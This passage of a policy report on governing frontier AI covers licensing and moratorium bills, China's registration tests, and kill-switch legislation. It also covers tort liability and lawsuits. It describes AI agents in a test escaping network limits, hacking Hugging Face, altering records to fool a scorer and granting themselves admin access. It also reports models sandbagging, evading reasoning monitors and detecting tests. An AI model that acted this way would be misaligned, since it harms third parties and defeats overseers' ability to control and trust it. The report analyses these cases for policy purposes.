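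ITIF (2026), a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology, opposes the bill outright. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits because of speculative dangers, and that China would carry on regardless. The bill does direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and use export controls, but the American pause would not depend on either.

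ABC News reported that the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, but its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Other members of Congress have proposed milder measures. The Stop Rogue AI Act would produce voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the energy secretary set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI, according to the text reproduced by AGORA. A proposal summarised by the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes a similar programme, in which developers would have to take part and provide information on request. Compulsory evaluation could be a first step towards licensing, because an agency that had tested models for a few years would be much better prepared to approve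 or refuse them.

Sanders has also proposed a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. Inspectors could enforce this easily, because a data centre is hard to hide. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, so a moratorium would only slow the growth of computing power.

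### China's registration rules

China already has something close to prior approval. Since August 2023, a company there has had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Registration is officially only a filing, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it, so it works much like a licence. The administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

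A 2024 technical standard sets out what a company has to test. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and checks the model's answers against a list of 31 risks, which range from discrimination to inciting people to overthrow the state. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of permitted ones. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making a model refuse everything.

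Chinese companies have built some of the world's best open-weight models under these rules, so prior approval need not cripple an AI industry. But the rules are much less useful as a template for preventing a takeover. A chatbot can pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but not for attempts to escape. The rules also exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could automate its AI research without registering anything. Chinese officials have begun to discuss loss of control in voluntary guidance, but the registration tests mainly cover a model's answers.

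### Whether the tests can bear the weight

A licensing system meant to prevent a takeover would need tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards would catch it misbehaving. Recent evidence casts doubt on all three kinds of test.

Tests of a model's abilities don't work if the model sandbags, or deliberately does worse than it could. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models could sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence that they did so spontaneously. In a trial of ten detection methods that the institute published the same month, one team trained some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones.

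Even a little sandbagging could change a regulator's decision. Suppose a regulator refuses licences to models that complete 15% or more of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that could complete 16% but deliberately completed only 10% would get its licence.

Safeguards depend heavily on monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other software to check that reasoning for signs of trouble. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts to map how such oversight could weaken. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave some evidence that it was weakening, because Astra relies less on written reasoning than its predecessors did and so leaves monitors less to read. Transformer notes that this change came months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted.

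OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so, and overall Astra was less likely to break security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is reassuring about Astra's ordinary behaviour. But a safety case based on monitoring has to hold even if the model tries to evade it, and there the trend is bad. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring of reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to Transformer.

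A different problem with testing a model's tendencies is that the model may detect the test. Suspicion of being tested appeared much more often in Astra's output than in Sol's, and Astra's true rate of suspicion may be higher still because it writes down less of its reasoning. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this suspicion made Apollo's tests much less informative.

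Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test runs. If the runs represent real use, a regulator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3% (the rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of clean runs). If the model suspected a test in 90% of the runs, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 100 without writing it down. Even a limit of 0.3% would be too high for a model that carries out millions of tasks. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

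This makes good results hard to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI may have fixed the fault, or Astra may have recognised the kind of situation it was in. A regulator would want to know which before granting a licence, but couldn't tell from the score alone.

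Tests still catch some misbehavior. UK AISI reported that it had accidentally set a model an impossible task in an evaluation of hacking skills. The model kept trying to cheat, and it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute discovered this behavior only because the model had internet access, which is a small version of the dilemma that Cohen and colleagues described.

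A failed test is therefore strong evidence against a model, while a pass is weaker evidence of safety the more capable the model is. Regulators could use today's tests to refuse licences with some confidence. They could also approve models too weak to cause a catastrophe, although sandbagging would make that harder. For a model capable of a takeover, no existing test could support an approval, which is the best argument for banning such models until better tests exist. In the meantime, regulators could make readable reasoning a condition of a licence, which would give developers a commercial reason to preserve it.

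### Objections to licences and bans

Large companies may capture the regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI department would be at least as dependent on the industry, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Paying its staff well and barring them from joining a developer soon after they leave would help. Even an imperfect regulator can be worth having, since flying on large airliners has become extremely safe under this system.

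Licences may also protect established companies from competitors, to a degree that depends on the threshold. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. If an application cost $20 million in tests and staff, it would more than double the cost of the smaller run but add only about 14% to the larger one. Start-ups would therefore have good reason to complain about the Sanders-Casar threshold, but much less if it were ten times higher. A government could also charge small applicants less, as the United States does for medicines.

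To weigh ITIF's objection about lost benefits, suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year, so that a one-year pause would lead to a million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.012 percentage points, or one in 8,000. People who put the risk at several per cent will find a reduction that large easy to believe, but those who think the true risk may be zero won't. A pause also achieves nothing if nobody uses the time to make AI safer. A permanent ban needs a stronger case, because the benefits would be lost every year. The bill wouldn't restrict less advanced AI, so some of the benefits would remain.

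The objection that licensing concentrates power in the state is harder to answer. A department that decides who may build advanced AI could reward loyal companies or punish critical ones. China's registration tests, which screen for political content as well as discrimination, show how easily a safety licence can also be used for censorship. The Sanders-Casar department would have a cabinet secretary whom the president could dismiss. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a somewhat safer design, because no more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Requiring written reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals to the courts would also make abuse harder. None of this would help much if a government kept the most powerful systems for itself, so a ban would have to apply to the military and intelligence agencies too.

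Approval before release may also come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in an internal test. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has this weakness because it defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", according to congress.wiki. The Sanders-Casar bill does better by requiring a plan before development and banning the development of superintelligence as well as its release. But it doesn't require final approval until just before public deployment, so a company could use a finished model for months of AI research before seeking that approval.

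Regulators could borrow from nuclear licensing and require a developer to get separate approval for each step that adds danger, such as beginning training, continuing past fixed points, and using the model inside the company. An inspector who found partway through training that a model was more capable than its developer had predicted could refuse permission to continue, weeks or months before anyone outside the company could use it. Regulators would also need to know how much of the development work AI was doing. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, sponsored by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would help the National Institute of Standards and Technology track this when laboratories work with federal evaluators, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

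## Ordering a running AI system to be shut down

An AI system can go wrong during testing or after its developer has approved it. Governments may then want the power to make a company slow the system down or switch it off. The best evidence on how that would work comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack computer systems. The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that the company never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. OpenAI had reduced safeguards to see how much its models could do, but had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

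The agents got around that barrier. They turned a piece of shared software into a message board, used the same software to reach the internet, and divided up the work. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The groups concluded that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

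The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI said the breach did not affect its customers' data.

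| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to the message board, but staff let the test continue |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the shared software, and agents get back onto the internet the same day |
| 9 July | Agents start attacking outside services |
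| 11 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Their access spreads to several groups of servers |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, using AI to sort through its security alerts. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attackers had taken any of its data.

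### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) just after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill has some support from people who think a ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who withheld his endorsement from the Sanders-Casar bill, praised the Kill Switch Act because no current law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

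The bill before the U.S. Congress would give the homeland security secretary 90 days to issue rules, working through the government's cybersecurity agency. Those rules would require covered companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

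After an incident, the secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending a few accounts to shutting down the whole system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither could veto the order. The company would have to carry out the order, warn users, and preserve the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could study what had happened. Officials would then check that the company had complied.

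A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the larger fine might not be enough by itself, because a company ordered to stop a product that earned $30 million a day would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. But the attorney general could also go to court, and executives are much less likely to defy a judge.

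The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred", but three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: interfering with a shutdown, hiding something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. The secretary could therefore act on an early sign of a takeover, before anyone is hurt. The fourth kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage.

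### Applying the bill to the breach

The bill would probably not have covered the event that prompted it. The table takes its main conditions in turn.

| Condition in the bill | Facts in July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The system took more than $100 million of computing to develop | The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably |
| The company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | OpenAI sells other models but never released this one | Unclear |
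| The system pursued a goal its developer did not intend | Agents broke into another company | Yes |
| The system hid something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Agents altered records of their actions to fool a scorer | Arguable |
| The incident happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | It began in a structured test | Probably not |

The bill may cover OpenAI's research model even though OpenAI never released it. The bill defines a covered system only by its cost, while a company must offer a system to others to be covered. If OpenAI qualified because of an older product, a court could decide that its duties extended to every expensive model it ran, including unreleased ones. OpenAI would argue that the bill applies only to the particular system a company sells, and the wording supports that reading at least as well.

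The exclusion for testing is harder to avoid, because it appears in the definitions of both an incident and loss of control. The bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. Even if the red-teaming ended when the agents escaped, OpenAI could argue that this exclusion still applied because the agents were trying to pass the test when they broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, so the exclusion could leave a whole class of serious incidents outside the bill.

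The government would have a better argument about what happened earlier. The agents first used the message board and reached the internet in May, during training runs. Training a model is not obviously a structured test. If those events counted as a loss of control, and if the company became "aware" of them when a team noticed them in late May, a report would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could contest both points, but Congress could settle them by stating that the bill covers training.

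Covering unreleased models and incidents that spread beyond a test would close most of the remaining gap. Developers could still test models in a sealed laboratory without reporting every instance of misbehavior they see.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Broadband Breakfast reported no change to what the bill covers. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which might be a better place for rules on internal tests.

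### Finding the system in time

Before officials can order a shutdown, somebody has to notice the problem and work out which company is running the system. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but still didn't know which model had attacked it. Even with all that evidence, the homeland security secretary would not have known on 16 July where to send an order. Developers could shorten this delay by keeping searchable records of the outside services their agents contact, so that they could quickly tell an official whether an attack came from their agents.

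OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble but had not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat flattering, because OpenAI has used lessons from the incident to improve the software.

An alert also has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the test. The on-call staff who investigated the June alert decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared software, OpenAI removed some exposed credentials and rebuilt the software. But the people leading that work did not realise how significant the message board was, even though colleagues had seen an agent using it in May.

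The bill's 15-day reporting period is far too long for an emergency like this one. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July. If OpenAI had noticed on the first day, its report would have been due on 24 July, 11 days after the attack ended. It actually connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, which would have made the report due on 4 August. Even a 72-hour limit starting on 9 July would have expired on 12 July, when the agents already had access to several groups of servers. Only a 24-hour limit would have required a report before they first ran code there.

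Fifteen days is a reasonable deadline for a careful report on an incident that has ended. If an incident is still under way, Congress could require a phone call within an hour and a written report later.

OpenAI has since given its own staff a much shorter deadline. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants software to eventually shut down activity in the most serious cases without waiting for a person.

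How much an automatic system should shut down depends on how often it is wrong. If a company runs a million agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will get 100 false alarms a day. Pausing 100 agents would be a nuisance, but no company could switch off its whole service 100 times a day. Software can therefore stop individual agents in seconds, while people decide whether to shut down a whole model. A government order will usually be slower than either, so it is most useful when a company refuses to act or doesn't realize how serious the problem is.

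### Whether the off switch would work

The US government has already caused a company to switch off its leading models. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had disabled both models for every customer by late that evening (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), less than seven hours after receiving the order.

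The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check people's nationality in real time. A company that can only switch off its whole system has to cut off everyone to comply with such an order. The bill would help by requiring companies to be able to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use.

The June order shows that one company can quickly withdraw a model running on computers it controls, but not that a company can stop a system that has spread or is trying to stay on. OpenAI (2026) reports that it stopped its test runs in July and later deactivated and encrypted the research model. But the agents had already overcome one attempt to shut them out, getting back onto the internet the day OpenAI finished its rebuild.

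The agents had also gained deep access to the systems that a company would use to control them. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and had read secrets that included credentials for its security monitoring tool. That day a different model, in a separate test, found a digital key left over from the earlier activity and used it to create new administrator access for itself. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt by the agents to block a shutdown. But agents with that much access might have been able to, so an off switch needs to be on equipment that no agent can reach. The company also has to remove whatever a system leaves behind, or the next model may use it.

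Drills are the only way to know whether all this works. Under the American bill, officials would check compliance after an emergency order, but the bill does not require drills, so the first full test of a company's shutdown switch could come during an emergency.

A British proposal is better on this point. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. The amendment, published by UK Parliament as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would require regular exercises, secure communication with the government, and a review before a data centre reopens. MPs from several parties sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by early June 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according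 to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The British amendment has the same gap as the American bill. It covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. An unreleased model that escaped from a British laboratory would not trigger the emergency powers, even if it was attacking the power grid.

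### Where a shutdown order cannot reach

A shutdown order depends on somebody controlling every running copy of the model, and nobody controls every copy of an open-weight model. To analyse the attack, Hugging Face downloaded such a model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Neither Z.ai nor any government could have switched off that copy remotely. An American order could reach a large US company that sells access to an open-weight model, but not the thousands of people who might be running it privately.

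Congressman Ted Lieu argues for his bill by citing the hacks that "advanced closed-weight models" are already carrying out (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Shutdown orders are best suited to these models, whose developers keep the parameters private. Such orders may become less useful, since OpenAI expects open models to match its agents' abilities soon.

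Copies abroad cause the same difficulty. If thieves or an escaped agent copied a model to a data centre in another country, the copy would keep running after the American developer switched off its own version. The bill would allow the secretary to investigate outside the United States where the law permits, but shutting down a copy there would require the other government's help. Officials could also ask internet companies to block the copy's traffic, which would slow it down but not stop it.

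An order can also fail because people need the service too much. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew in June. The bill would require officials writing the rules to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or older model. But a hospital or power company has to arrange such a backup in advance, because it might not learn of an order until its service stopped. Some businesses are already asking AI suppliers for ways to switch systems off, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

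The more people depended on an AI model, the slower officials would be to shut it down. Suppose that switching a model off for a day would cost its users $200 million and that leaving a dangerous one running would do $100 billion of damage. Shutting it down would be worthwhile if the chance that it was dangerous were above 0.2% ($200 million ÷ $100 billion). If people came to rely on the model 50 times as much, a day without it would cost $10 billion, and officials would need to believe the chance was above 10%. After a gradual takeover, officials might still be able to shut the model down but find it too expensive to do so.

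A shutdown could even help an attacker. Hugging Face first tried to study the intrusion with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety rules blocked much of the work (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Ordering a widely used model offline would similarly hinder everyone who relied on it for defence. Security teams therefore need a second model they can run themselves.

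### Preventing abuse of the power

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company that displeased it, or to help a competitor. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* warns that concentrating this power too much would make it a political or commercial weapon. The concern is plausible because the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic earlier in 2026.

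The order in June shows what can happen without a clear procedure. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could do everything the technique had revealed. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but outsiders couldn't judge who was right because the government had not published its reasons. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

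The AI Kill Switch Act would not have authorised that order, since a flaw in a model's safeguards is not one of the four kinds of incident it covers. But the Act would leave export controls in place, so an administration that found it too restrictive could go back to using them. Congress could prevent this by making the Act's procedure the only way to order a model shut down because of its behaviour.

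The two proposals protect companies in different ways:

| Safeguard | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | An incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, security or life |
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate if possible |
| First appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours, with a decision five days later | None specified |
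| Courts | Appeals court in Washington, if the company applies within 60 days | High Court, if officials step in to enforce the rules |
| Compensation | None specified | The High Court can order it |

The appeal process in the American bill is weak at the first stage. The company would have to appeal to the same secretary who issued the order, and the appeal would count as denied if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The order would stay in force throughout the appeal, which is sensible for a dangerous system, since a company could otherwise keep it running just by appealing. But the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for an order, so a mistaken or malicious order could last for months.

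Congress could guard against political misuse of shutdown orders without slowing the first response to an emergency. An order could take effect immediately but expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge had seen the evidence, in private if necessary, and agreed to extend it. An official who issued an order for political reasons would soon have to justify it to a court.

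## Liability, lawsuits and legal duties for AI systems

Courts can act against AI companies without a new regulator, because people can already sue over harm. Tort law, which covers harm outside any contract, can make a company pay compensation. Judges can also issue injunctions, which order a company to do something or to stop. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general called it the first suit of its kind by a state. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026).

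Florida's case is mainly about harm to ChatGPT users. Nobody could collect damages after an AI takeover, so lawyers worried about one have looked for ways to involve the courts before it happens.

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it was expected to prevent. For example, a safeguard that removed a 1% chance of a $500 million accident would be worth $5 million. If it cost $1 million, a company that left it out would be careless.

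This test works poorly for frontier AI. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably pursue its developer's intended objectives, a victim can't name a precaution that would have worked. Victims can also sue over a defective design, but they often have to show that a safer design was feasible. Developers may reply that no identifiable piece of programming produced the harmful output, according to National Law Review.

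Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to activities that are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating frontier AI development in much the same way. A court could do so without a new statute. Companies would probably object that AI is now too common to qualify, but very few companies build frontier models, even though a great many people use them.

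Strict liability would also give developers a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require, or to delay a model they couldn't make safe, though it can't make a company pay more in damages than it has.

### Punitive damages for near-misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a way around that limit. Courts normally award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would also have courts award them after a small accident, to make the developer pay for the catastrophe it had risked.

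Suppose that a project has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion.

A company worth $100 billion could pay at most that amount after the catastrophe, so its expected payment is only 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million. To make the company face the full risk, courts would have to recover the other $9.9 billion through near-misses. If the project has a 10% chance of causing one, the punitive damages would have to be

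$9.9 billion ÷ 10% = $99 billion,

which is nearly the whole company. If the chance is 1%, they would have to be $990 billion, and the company can't pay. The next table adds a company worth $2 trillion.

| Value of company | Chance of a near-miss | Punitive damages needed | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | $99 billion | 99% |
| $100 billion | 1% | $990 billion | 990% |
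| $2 trillion | 10% | $80 billion | 4% |
| $2 trillion | 1% | $800 billion | 40% |

Weil's proposal therefore works best for rich companies whose models are likely to have near-misses before a catastrophe. Even for them, it fails if the possible harm is large enough. With a 1% chance of $100 trillion in damage and a 10% chance of a near-miss, the $2 trillion company would have to pay $9.8 trillion after one. A model that behaved perfectly until it could take over would produce no near-misses, so its developer would never pay these damages.

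The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a near-miss did $50 million of damage, a $99 billion award would be 1,980 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, and a 10% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $45 million, less than 0.5% of what Weil's method needs to recover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises the constitutional problem, and doubts that such awards would make companies much more careful, because they are an indirect and noisy signal.

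Companies might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would set the highest damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Blocking a model from police websites would prevent another false tip like the one Claude sent in Philadelphia, but would do almost nothing to prevent a takeover. Measures that stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test would probably also reduce the risk of a takeover, so the Hugging Face breach would justify a much larger award. A jury would have to estimate that difference, which AI researchers themselves can't agree on.

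Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the incentive, but the figures above support his critics on takeover, because courts could recover the full cost only in favourable conditions. Lawsuits also give other companies less guidance than one might hope. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so almost none produce a precedent.

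### What compulsory insurance would change

A law could require developers to carry insurance so that victims could claim more money, but the effect would be tiny for a catastrophe. If the $100 billion company had to buy $50 billion of cover, the expected payment would rise from $100 million to $150 million, still far below the expected harm of $10 billion.

Insurance would make more difference to near-misses. An insurer that covered a 10% chance of paying $99 billion would charge at least $9.9 billion, and the developer would have to pay before it started the project. It could lower its premium by making the model safer. California and some other states don't allow insurance against punitive damages, so legislators there would have to change the law first. In theory, cover for a 1% chance of $990 billion would cost the same $9.9 billion, but it would be very hard to find an insurer that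 could pay the claim. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite an AI catastrophe, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction. It argues that insurance could still help, because measures against lesser disasters should also reduce the largest risks where the two are correlated. Weil would require more insurance as a model's dangerous abilities grow, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer with billions at stake could insist on inspecting a developer's monitoring, or refuse to sell a policy. If insurance were compulsory, a refusal could in effect stop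 a project that no regulator had examined. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft, and even day-care providers, unable to afford insurance or sometimes to get it at all.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power insurance as a model for AI. The owner of a large American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants, and a shared fund could give AI companies the same reason to watch one another. But $16 billion is less than 0.2% of the $10 trillion in the example.

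*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government insure the risks private companies can't, and charge developers according to the risk. In the example, the premium would be $10 billion, charged without waiting for a near-miss. This solves the problem in theory, but someone has to set the price. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%, the premium could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. The scheme would also need a new law and a public body to run it.

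### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more capable AI. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar ban.

The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: developing AI that improves itself, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a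 public nuisance, meaning that it endangers public health or interferes with people's use of their property. Their evidence includes the Hugging Face breach and warnings from the heads of the companies themselves.

The plaintiffs want an injunction rather than money. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems when the suit was filed, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. It would also stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI, which is the first step in the argument for a sudden takeover.

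Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the non-profits have a reasonable chance of meeting this requirement.

It will be harder to show that the companies are doing anything illegal. The claim about hacking is the strongest, because breaking into computers is a crime, though usually only if it's intentional. No law forbids developing AGI. In SB 53, California's legislators chose to make frontier developers disclose risks rather than stop work, and the companies can argue that a judge shouldn't impose a ban that the legislature didn't pass. California judges have often declined to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complicated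 questions of economic policy.

Courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products before. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that companies that had promoted lead paint decades earlier must pay to remove it from homes. But that paint was already poisoning children, while an AI takeover is a prediction. The executives' warnings don't fully make up for this difference, because a company head who sees a 25% chance of things going very badly has not admitted that the next model will be the cause. Hetzscholdt, who finds the evidence of control problems substantial, also criticises the complaint for treating an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it.

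Winning the lawsuit would still leave problems. The judge would have to decide whether a model that was better at programming but worse at medicine was "more capable". Appeals could take years, and the order would bind only the companies in the case, so other developers, including those in China, could carry on.

According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled as of 13 November. There was still no sign of a ruling in early December.

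State governments have brought narrower cases. In September Florida asked the judge in its case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Its attorney general argued that the company can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). A state doesn't need to prove that it diverted resources, and a judge may find it easier to require oversight than to freeze a whole industry.

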